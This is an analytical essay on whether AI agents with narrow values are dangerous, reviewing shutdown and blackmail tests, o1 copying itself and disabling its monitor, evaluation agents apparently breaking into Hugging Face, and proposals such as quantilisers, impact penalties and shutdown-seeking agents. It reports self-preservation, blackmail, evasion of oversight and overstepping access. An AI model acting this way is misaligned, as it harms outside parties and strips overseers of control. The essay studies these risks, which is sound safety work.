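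An agent that cared only about maximising the number of maths problems it solved wouldn't have stopped because someone clearly told it to. The models' obedience suggests either that they had more than one value or that their one value was something like following instructions. If it was following instructions, an unclear instruction would leave the goal unclear, and the model could do damage by guessing wrong. The Google DeepMind researchers similarly see the main danger as accidents that neither the user nor the model intended.

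### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated firm, where each model had an ordinary business task and could read the firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models from the major companies.

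In the main version, the model faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between its assigned goal and the firm's plans, so either could explain the blackmail. Anthropic also tried versions in which the replacement would share the model's goal, which should matter to a paperclip maximiser but not to a survival agent. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, reports that only Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its own replacement. It also quotes GPT-4.5's reasoning in one blackmail run, which mentions an "explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence".

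These results come closer than the shutdown tests to showing that models value survival for its own sake. But the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only option left. The scenario also resembled a familiar kind of story, with an affair, a deadline and a machine that had access to everyone's email. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that fight back when someone tries to switch them off, and the models may have continued this one in the usual way.

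The models' own comments complicate that explanation. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real rather than as a test. One might expect the opposite if it had been playing a part in an obvious fiction. However, a character in a story also treats the story as real, so a model's written statement that the situation is real is weak evidence about why it acts.

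Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), fits the idea that stories influence the behaviour. As Chin describes it, training Claude on examples of safety principles and on fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail in the test from 65 to 19 per cent. Recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. But the same training might also weaken a real preference for survival, so these results don't settle the question. The training also didn't remove every fault. Anthropic's researchers found four other kinds of bad behaviour in agents working alone, including secretly altering computer code and helping a user commit fraud, neither of which requires a wish to survive.

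Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, had seen something similar at much lower rates in 2024. Apollo gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages suggesting that the firm would soon replace it. In about 2 per cent of tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement, and in about 5 per cent it tried to disable the system monitoring it. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1 per cent of tests. Apollo described these as tests of what o1 could do, and they are weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. The effect of the wording also suggests that o1 was protecting the goal Apollo had just given it, and that survival was a means to that goal.

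### Agents that can starve

In the shutdown and blackmail tests, a person threatened the model. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) instead put language models in a simulation where they could starve. It was adapted from Sugarscape, an older computer simulation in which simple agents collect food on a grid. The language model agents, which were not programmed to survive, used up energy and died if it reached zero. They could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other.

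When food was plentiful, the agents shared and reproduced. In extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked other agents in more than 80 per cent of cases. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison, the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Those that refused gave up the task to stay alive, unlike Palisade's models, which had resisted shutdown to finish a task.

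The refusals look like survival-seeking, but they could also be sensible for the task, since an agent that dies in the poison can't bring back any treasure. Someone who sends a colleague to fetch a file from a burning building usually doesn't want him to die trying. A third of the agents went anyway, which an agent that valued only survival would not have done if it understood the danger. Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from human writing, and the mixture of sharing, attacking and obeying does look more like the behavior found in human writing than like that of an agent with a single value.

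*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that varied the agents' values directly. A community of 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o, worked in three factories, and each agent had to consume about one unit of resources a day to live. Each factory's output rose with the number of workers and then levelled off, and its workers shared the output equally. The factories could make a total of 25 units a day at full efficiency, but the paper's formula gives only about 17 if the agents spread themselves evenly. At first the factories didn't produce enough to feed everyone, but each agent started with seven to nine units and could live on those for a while.

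Zhang and colleagues used instructions to strengthen or weaken one value at a time from a list of ten that psychologists use to describe people. Without benevolence, or without concern for security, the population quickly collapsed. When they strengthened the desire for power or for stimulation, the population stayed low. Changing conformity made almost no difference. Weakening tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled down.

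The community's survival sometimes changed abruptly as more agents received the altered value. This happened once benevolence was weakened in about a quarter of the agents, or once the desire for power was altered in about three quarters. Zhang and colleagues also report deception, power-seeking and self-preservation among individual agents when the critical values were wrong.

This is one of the few experiments to test what happens when agents lose a value that people care about. Its results support the claims that omitting one value can ruin a whole community and that some omissions do little harm. But the agents still had other values, and GPT-4o can imitate a character without benevolence. Selfish behavior from agents instructed to be selfish is better evidence of what selfishness does in a crowded economy than of what GPT-4o values without such instructions.

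### Drifting into a single need

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models become single-minded without being asked to, using simple tasks that required balance. In some tasks, a model had to keep a need near a target level, as a body does with water, where too much was as bad as too little. In others, it had to manage several needs at once or divide its effort between goods with diminishing returns. The models played for many rounds and saw the results after each.

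The models often did well at first, which suggests that they understood the task. In some runs they did well to the end, but in others they began to pile up one good without limit, neglected the rest, and usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to the runaway maximisers of the older literature. They argue that the models weren't simply confused, because their failures went in a particular direction.

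There may be a more ordinary explanation. A language model continues the text in front of it. After dozens of rounds of choosing similar amounts of the same thing, a natural continuation is to choose it again, perhaps in a slightly larger amount. That would produce runaway behaviour without any value behind it. Researchers could test this by hiding the earlier rounds from the model, or shuffling them, and checking whether the drift still appeared.

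This result and the finding by Hägele and colleagues that longer work led to more random errors could both be right, although they seem to conflict. In the balancing tasks, models went wrong at unpredictable moments but behaved predictably afterwards. Someone who looked only at how much outcomes varied from run to run would therefore see inconsistency, even though the model kept collecting a single good within each bad run. That behaviour within a run matters more to anyone who depends on the neglected goods.

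### Training that strengthens talk of self-preservation

A model can also acquire a tendency towards self-preservation without anyone deliberately rewarding it. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two replies is better, then training a second model to predict these preferences and supply the reward. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that people's choices show which reply they prefer but not why. If a model's better replies also tend to contain something undesirable, training may strengthen that too.

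Suppose half of a model's replies mention that it would like to keep running, and those replies are better written than the rest. Someone who reads four replies and picks the best written will pick one that mentions this about 94 per cent of the time, even if they don't care whether it does. Training on these choices would teach the model to mention it more often.

Hahm and colleagues first demonstrated this with a harmless bias, the frequent use of the word "AI". They deliberately trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use the word often in its better replies but not in its worse ones. GPT-4.1 then ranked the replies in place of a human judge. After preference training, nearly all of the model's replies contained the word, up from 19 per cent. When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79 per cent of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself.

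The researchers then repeated part of the experiment with nine other biases, including self-preservation and the pursuit of resources. This time they sampled up to 16 replies and kept the one that scored highest, rather than retraining the model on the preferences. All nine biases became more common as the number of replies grew.

The danger depends on the link between quality and bias, which the researchers had built in. When they made the two kinds of reply about equally good, the bias stopped growing. Nobody has shown that a model would develop such a link with self-preservation by itself, and a model that writes about wanting to exist may not act on it. The experiment is closer to a proof of possibility. It makes it a little more plausible that a goal of survival could start as a by-product of training and then become entrenched. Earlier support for that idea came mainly from a video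 game with a misplaced coin.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case occurred in July 2026, during an evaluation that was not designed to test self-preservation. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out computer security tasks when agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers and had no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 describes the events.

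METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

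METR's account of the agents' main motive doesn't involve survival. An agent may have to keep running to find out how a test works, but staying on would then be a means to that goal, as it was for the models that had maths problems to finish.

The attack looks much more like the pursuit of a single goal. An agent that cares about doing well in a test benefits from knowing how the test is scored, and another company may hold information that helps. Hugging Face's losses were a side effect. Omohundro's chess robot would break into other people's computers for a similar reason.

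The break-in doesn't show that the agents had a single value. About 500 of the 1,200 didn't take part. If all of them had been strict maximisers of the same score with the same information, they would probably have made the same choice, although some may have had other work or never seen the relevant messages. An agent could also have many motives for wanting to know how a test is scored. A student who reads the marking scheme may want a high mark, or may just want to know what the examiner is asking for. The break-in alone is consistent with both of the motives Turner distinguishes, wanting reward and wanting to complete the task.

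An agent can pursue a score single-mindedly during a test without caring about it afterwards, just as a person can be ruthless only while playing a board game. The incident is therefore evidence that current agents can pursue a narrow target together at an outsider's expense, but much weaker evidence that they have a lasting value that would guide them elsewhere. Whether or not they had such a value, the agents pursued the target long enough to harm Hugging Face.

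## Whether more values or weaker optimisation would prevent the harm

Designers could give more values to an agent that has too few, or they could leave its values alone and make it optimise less strongly. Weaker optimisation could help because the argument that such an agent causes harm assumes it takes every gain, however small. More values help only if the agent combines them in the right way, and weaker optimisation usually makes the agent less useful.

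### Two values in a weighted sum

Suppose an agent again has 10 units of a resource to divide between two goods, $x$ and $y$. This time its designers tell it to value both, and they make $x$ slightly more important:

$$U = 0.6x + 0.4y$$

As with the plain sum $x + 0.01y$ earlier, a unit of $x$ is always worth more to the agent than a unit of $y$. It puts all ten units into $x$ and scores 6, while an equal split would score 5. With weights of 0.501 and 0.499, it would still put everything into $x$.

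Suppose the designers choose $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ instead. The first unit of $y$ adds 1 to the agent's utility, while the tenth unit of $x$ adds about 0.16, so the agent shifts units from $x$ to $y$ until it has five of each. If $x$ matters more, the designers can restore the weights. An agent that maximises $0.6\sqrt{x} + 0.4\sqrt{y}$ chooses about 6.9 units of $x$ and 3.1 of $y$.

Designers often leave out diminishing returns like these. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) says that the usual practice in machine learning is to add more weighted terms to one objective, and warns that one term often ends up dominating what the system learns. Its example is an attempt to write Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a sum of three terms.

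### Goals with a target level

An agent with diminishing returns still wants more of everything. It would rather have 20 units than 10, and 20 million rather than 20. A *homeostatic* goal removes this by setting a target level and penalising the agent for missing it on either side. For two goods with targets $x^*$ and $y^*$, a simple version is

$$U = -(x-x^*)^2-(y-y^*)^2$$

If the targets are 3 and 4, the agent uses seven of its ten units and leaves the other three alone, because using an eighth would lower its score.

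The idea comes from theories of animal behaviour. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a model in which an animal acts to reduce its *drive*, the gap between its current internal state and a stable one. Hunger is one such gap, which eating closes. A machine can similarly get a reward for closing a gap. The reward can never exceed the size of the gap, which ought to make cheating less worthwhile.

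In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether more values would prevent the harm. Simulated agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Besides the reward for finishing, they had three needs, relieved by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the total drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. At each step, the agent received a reward equal to the fall in drive, which was negative if the drive rose. Over an attempt, these rewards added up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent could collect more than 0.75 from them.

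Metoyer then gave the agents a button that set all three needs to zero. An ideal maximiser would press it once or twice and then finish the task, since he found routes that did both and earned at least 1.46 on every layout he checked. The trained agents mostly did neither well, and their choices stayed close to random. Only 2 of 80 learned the task with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to get the task done in every run.

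A limit on the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn what its designers wanted. But the failure was mild. The agents wasted their time on a grid, and none of them had any use for more resources. Language models also have trouble with target levels. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that some of the models they tested drifted into accumulating a single good.

### The dispute over a single reward

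In 2021 the computer scientists Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward could account for every ability that makes up intelligence. They imagined an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, build tools, persuade people to help and found a company.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that this sounded very much like the paperclip maximiser. They objected mainly to the reward being a *scalar*, a single number. They wanted agents to receive one number for each objective and to keep the numbers separate.

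Silver and his co-authors had said that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weights can't pick out some sensible compromises. Suppose a driverless taxi can follow one of three policies, and each gets marks out of ten for speed and for safety:

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Half of each | $\sqrt{\text{speed}}+\sqrt{\text{safety}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
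| Race | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3.16 |
| Crawl | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.16 |
| Drive normally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Whatever share of the weight goes to speed, either racing or crawling scores at least 5, while normal driving always scores 4, so no choice of weights leads the taxi to drive normally. Adding the square roots of the scores does lead it to drive normally. That sum is also a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against using a single number in general.

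Some rankings can't be represented by a single number. For example, a taxi might put safety strictly first and consider speed only to break ties, which decision theorists call a lexicographic ordering. If safety varies continuously, no utility function can represent this ordering. It would also be impractical, because the taxi would never leave the garage if staying there were even slightly safer.

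*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single reward can capture a designer's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are the consistency conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The fifth is, roughly, that putting the same event before each of two possible futures must scale the difference in value between them by a factor that doesn't depend on which futures they are.

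One of the older conditions, *independence*, rules out some natural-looking goals. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible, provided that its average safety margin doesn't fall below zero. Careful driving earns £50 a day with a margin of 0, and reckless driving earns £80 with a margin of −1. Only careful driving is allowed, so the firm prefers it. Now suppose the firm must toss a coin each morning, and on tails the cars stay parked, earning nothing with a margin of +1. Careful driving now averages £25 with a margin of 0.5, and reckless driving averages £40 with a margin of 0. Reckless driving is now allowed, so the firm prefers it. Independence forbids this kind of reversal, so no single reward can express the firm's goal.

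*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that each drive of a living thing, such as keeping the right temperature, is "a constraint to satisfy, not a quantity to maximize". That may be true of animals, but the taxi firm example is a reason for some caution about copying it, because passengers on a reckless day are in just as much danger no matter how many cars stayed parked the day before.

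Bowling and colleagues also give a method that covers diminishing returns, which is to reward the agent at each step by the amount that step raised its utility. Under the square-root rule, the first brick would earn 1 and the fifth about 0.24. Whoever assigns the reward then has to count the bricks, because the latest one looks the same as the others. Keeping track is often easy, but it can require remembering everything that has happened.

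So whether an agent uses one number or several seems to matter less for preventing harm than how it trades one value against another. A better argument for separate numbers, made by Vamplew and colleagues, is that people can inspect them. An agent that keeps safety and speed separate can report how much of one it gave up for the other, and can hand a decision to a person when it meets a trade-off it wasn't trained on. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's life against production. They concede that a superintelligent machine might deceive the people checking it, and that their approach doesn't guarantee that such a machine would be manageable.

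### What more values leave open

None of these measures protects a value that nobody listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system had two values and still sacrificed the two that its designers had left out. Diminishing returns on the listed values wouldn't have changed that, because the system would still have gained something from each extra unit. A longer list makes it less likely that an important value is missing, but it doesn't reduce the harm to any value that is still left out.

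Target levels do better here. The agent with targets of 3 and 4 left three units unused, and people could have used them for whatever the designers had forgotten. This is probably the strongest argument for homeostatic goals.

Another approach is to protect people's ability to get what they want, whatever that is. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective that measures people's power to pursue many possible goals and gives extra weight to those with the least power. It cautiously concludes that an agent that softly maximised this measure, favouring better actions without always choosing the best, might be safer than one that maximised utility directly. Designers would no longer have to list what people value, but they would have to measure power correctly, and an agent could exploit mistakes in that measure too.

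Targets also have their own weakness, which is that an agent may keep working after reaching one to become more certain that it has succeeded. The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this *entrenchment*. Their example is a maximiser that gets utility only if there are at least 1,000 paperclips. With a million, it may be 99.999 per cent confident that it has succeeded, but it keeps making more to raise that figure. Salib's dust-cleaning AI, which rechecks its work forever, is another example.

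A penalty for overshooting stops the extra paperclips but not the checking. If $n$ is the true number, the agent's expected penalty is

$$E[(n-1000)^2]=(E[n]-1000)^2+\text{Var}(n)$$

An agent that wants 1,000 paperclips can still reduce its uncertainty when its best estimate is that it has exactly 1,000. It can recount them, buy better cameras or keep out anyone who might take one. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that a deadline may help, since an agent that wants 1,000 paperclips by the end of the year has no reason to keep protecting them in January. But it might continue if it isn't certain that the year has ended.

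More checking soon brings only tiny gains, so even a weak second value could stop an agent from continuing to check. In the same way, it could stop an already fairly safe survival agent from seeking more safety.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

The entrenching agent has a modest target, but it is still a maximiser, because it always takes the action most likely to meet the target. A *satisficer* doesn't. It sets a threshold and accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches it:

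$$EU(a)\ge t$$

A satisficer accepts the first option that is good enough, like a driver who takes the first decent parking space. If a 95 per cent chance of making 1,000 paperclips is good enough, the agent can order some wire, run a machine for an afternoon and stop.

Satisficing removes an agent's reason to prefer extreme plans but gives it no reason to avoid them. Seizing a steelworks reaches the threshold just as an ordinary plan does, and the rule doesn't prefer either one. The agent's choice therefore depends on the order in which it searches. If it considers ordinary plans first, it will probably find one that is good enough before it gets to the steelworks, but if it finds the steelworks plan first, it will choose that and stop looking.

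Later work replaces the threshold with a target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that try to meet several targets on average, without maximising anything. Such an agent might aim for averages of 1,000 paperclips and 50 units of energy. Targets for averages rule out many extreme plans but not all, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million paperclips also averages 1,000. The agent therefore needs another rule for choosing among the plans that meet its targets.

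### Sampling from ordinary actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent she called a *quantiliser*. MIRI's announcement of her paper gives the example of a maximiser whose task is to make money on the stock market and which gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as the trades human traders make, weighted by how often they make them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one at random. With $q=0.1$, it chooses from the best tenth of human trades. With $q=1$, it only imitates the traders, and as $q$ approaches zero, it comes closer to choosing the best trade any of them would ever make.

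Picking at random limits the danger. If people take an action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantiliser takes it with probability

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

because at worst the action belongs to the best fraction, and keeping only that fraction makes everything in it $1/q$ times as likely. The expected harm can therefore grow by a factor of $1/q$ at most. Suppose one human trade in a million sets off a crash, and that trade is also the most profitable of all. A maximiser would choose it every time. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ chooses it at most once in 10,000 times.

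*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares sampling from ordinary actions to taking an apple from a large heap in which one is rotten. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple, even without knowing which one is rotten. The paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy set of actions would come from. People have never run a country's electricity grid with the speed and reach of a machine, so for that job there may be no ordinary actions to sample.

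The bound also weakens as people want better results from the agent. To match a person's best result in a million attempts, the agent needs a $q$ of about one in a million. At that $q$, the bound doesn't rule out the agent causing the crash with certainty.

Long tasks cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent quantilises each of six steps separately with $q=0.1$, and each step of some disastrous plan is something people do one time in ten. If the steps are independent, people would complete the whole plan about once in a million attempts. But quantilising can make each step ten times as likely, so the agent might complete the plan every time. If the agent instead quantilised once, over whole plans, it would be at most ten times as likely as people to complete the disastrous one, though it would need a good sample of whole plans to choose from.

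In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee depends on what the agent's utility function leaves out. Suppose 99 per cent of ordinary trades each bring the public an unmeasured benefit of £1, and the other 1 per cent each do £99 of unmeasured damage. The benefits and damage cancel out on average, so human trading looks harmless. If the damaging trades are also the most profitable, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ chooses only those and does £99 of damage each time. The $1/q$ bound still holds if the damage is counted without subtracting the benefits, but anyone who had looked only at the average would have expected no damage. If the unmeasured benefits could be of any size, they could offset damage of any size in that average.

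Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. A system that maximised the score leaned over and fell. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with a system that simply imitated people, a quantiliser did clearly better on the hopping task and somewhat worse on the other two. These were small experiments from 2019, with five trained agents for each quantiliser setting, and they are weak evidence about present systems.

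Turner's results on power-seeking in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also apply to quantilisers. Given suitable options, a quantiliser would seek power under most settings of its goal. This doesn't contradict the bound, because if people very rarely seize power, a quantiliser with a moderate $q$ will rarely do it either, even if most goals would favour it.

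Developers may not accept the loss of performance that comes with weaker optimisation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects this loss to be significant, because the restriction applies to everything an agent does, not only the dangerous part, and it doesn't expect the added safety to justify it. The paper gives a more favourable assessment of training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and instead rewards each step according to an overseer's approval. For example, an agent that writes both a program and its tests might learn to set itself easy tests. It has no incentive to do so if its reward for the tests doesn't depend on whether the program later passes them. Experiments with language model agents have found that this method works for plans of several steps, though an overseer can still approve a bad step by mistake.

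### Penalties for side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot would have done no harm if it had left every unmentioned attribute unchanged, but nobody can list all those attributes. Some researchers have tried to avoid needing a list by penalising the agent for changing what it would be able to do next.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, summarise *relative reachability* as penalising an action for making desirable states of the world harder to reach. A robot that breaks a vase is penalised because it can never get back to a room with a whole vase in it. If it only moves the vase, it avoids this penalty because it can move the vase back.

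*Attainable utility preservation* looks at goals instead of states. Turner and two colleagues proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers give the agent its main reward $R$ and also a set of auxiliary goals, which it isn't supposed to pursue. For each auxiliary goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could achieve if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then devoted itself to that goal. Let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

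$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

The top of the fraction is the total change in what the agent could achieve, and the bottom puts that change on a common scale. The number $\lambda$ determines how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel across a room and the shortest route goes through a vase of flowers. The table gives invented figures for the most the robot could achieve on three auxiliary goals after each action.

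| Auxiliary goal | Doing nothing | Going through the vase | Going round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping flowers in water | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Standing at the window | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Having a full battery | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Going through the vase changes the total by 6 out of 20, so the penalty is $0.3\lambda$. Going round changes it by 1, so the penalty is $0.05\lambda$. If the main reward is 1 for the short route and 0.9 for the long one, the robot goes round whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.4.

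The formula penalises increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. This is useful against power-seeking, because an agent that seized a steelworks could then do much better at many of those goals, and the formula would penalise each improvement.

In tests on small grids, agents of this kind completed their tasks while avoiding damage that their main reward didn't cover. Turner reports in his dissertation that this worked even when the auxiliary goals were random. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the one its designers should have given it. But the grids were small enough for the agents to calculate how well they could achieve every auxiliary goal, which is impossible in a city.

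The penalty measures what the agent could still do, so it can miss harm to people that leaves the agent's abilities unchanged. A robot that read someone's diary aloud at a party could still stand at the window about as well as before. The penalty can also be too small. If the main reward is the number of paperclips, a plan that makes a million of them still scores 990,000 after a penalty of 10,000. Doing nothing is also a poor standard of safety for some jobs, such as steering a car at 70 miles an hour.

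Overman and Bayati try to repair two of the method's practical faults. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules, and they penalise an action by how much its scores differ from those of a cautious default. They also adjust $\lambda$ as the agent works:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss from the latest action, $\alpha$ is the loss rate the operators will tolerate, and $\eta$ controls how fast the agent adapts. If a violation counts as a loss of 1 and the operators tolerate 5 per cent, each violation raises $\lambda$ by $0.95\eta$ and each clean action lowers it by $0.05\eta$, so undoing one violation takes nineteen clean actions. In the long run, no more than about one action in twenty is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove this even when an adversary chooses the situations,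 as long as a cautious enough agent would eventually stop causing violations.

In experiments, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately trying to misbehave while repairing software. The method also made an agent in a set of text adventure games behave more ethically without losing much reward. Violation rates were close to the chosen targets.

This makes the method promising for harms that people can see and survive. The rule adjusts $\lambda$ in response to violations after they happen, so if nobody notices a violation, $\lambda$ keeps drifting downwards. The rule also controls how often losses occur on average, which doesn't help if people can't recover from the first serious violation.

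### An agent that wants to shut down

Instead of adding values, Goldstein and Robinson propose building an AI with one final value, its own shutdown. This is the opposite of valuing self-preservation, so an engineer who unplugged the AI would be fulfilling its goal.

Such an agent would be useless if it could simply turn itself off, so its designers put the shutdown button out of reach and offer access in return for work. They can also choose an obstacle that only a dangerous ability would overcome. If they fear that the AI will learn to hack, they keep the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the AI does learn to hack, it will open the safe and turn itself off, and the designers will know that it had become dangerous.

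Goldstein and Robinson think an agent that values only its own shutdown would largely avoid entrenchment. An agent that has made 1,000 paperclips can keep checking them forever, but one that has shut down can't check anything. A shutdown-seeking agent might still entrench itself first, for instance by disabling anyone who could interrupt its one attempt, but they argue that fighting humanity would usually be riskier than just pressing the shutdown button.

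An agent's definition of itself matters as much when it wants to be shut down as when it wants to survive. An agent that wants to be shut down might try to destroy every computer in the world if it regards every copy of its program as itself. If it wants only a temporary shutdown, it has a reason to set up defences against being harmed while it is off.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer develops the idea of an AI whose main goal is to be shut down, with a useful task as a second goal to pursue if it can't shut down. He lists ways this could go wrong. The AI might blow up the world to be sure of ending itself, or build other powerful AIs to help it do so. It might also take years to find a way to shut itself down, and disappear after people had come to depend on it.

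Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme would keep people from ever building a dangerous AI, but acknowledges that the proof assumes a lot. It assumes that any dangerous set of abilities exceeds some lesser set that is enough to reach the button. It also assumes that developers will test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one, that this AI will press the button at once, and that people will then stop building stronger AIs. The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off can always make the button harder to reach instead of stopping.

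Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that it is hard to design an agent that doesn't care whether its shutdown button is pressed, which would be a neater solution. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed or to get it pressed, even when doing so sets back their other goals. Goldstein and Robinson accept an agent that tries to get the button pressed, because they think that is the safer mistake.

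An agent that wants people to press its shutdown button can give them reasons to press it. Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015. The most worrying case is a threat. Suppose an AI wants to be shut down, but its owners may find it too useful to turn off. It estimates a 95% chance of shutdown after a year of honest work and a 99% chance if it threatens to black out a city. It gives the people in the city no weight, so it makes the threat to gain the extra four percentage points.

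The owners can at least give the AI what it wants without losing much. If they press the button, they lose a useful machine but have nothing more to fear from it. But they may not believe the threat until the AI has cut power to a few streets, and they may hesitate to press the button if the AI is running a hospital.

Goldstein and Robinson treat threats as a fault in the agent's surroundings, which its designers can correct in the next version. They suggest making misbehaviour a worse route to shutdown than work. If an AI made threats, its operators would shut it down slowly, cutting its computing power until it could no longer manipulate anyone but was still barely running. This could work well if the operators control the AI's computing power. A more capable AI might have copied itself elsewhere before making the threat, and the operators then couldn't impose a slow shutdown.
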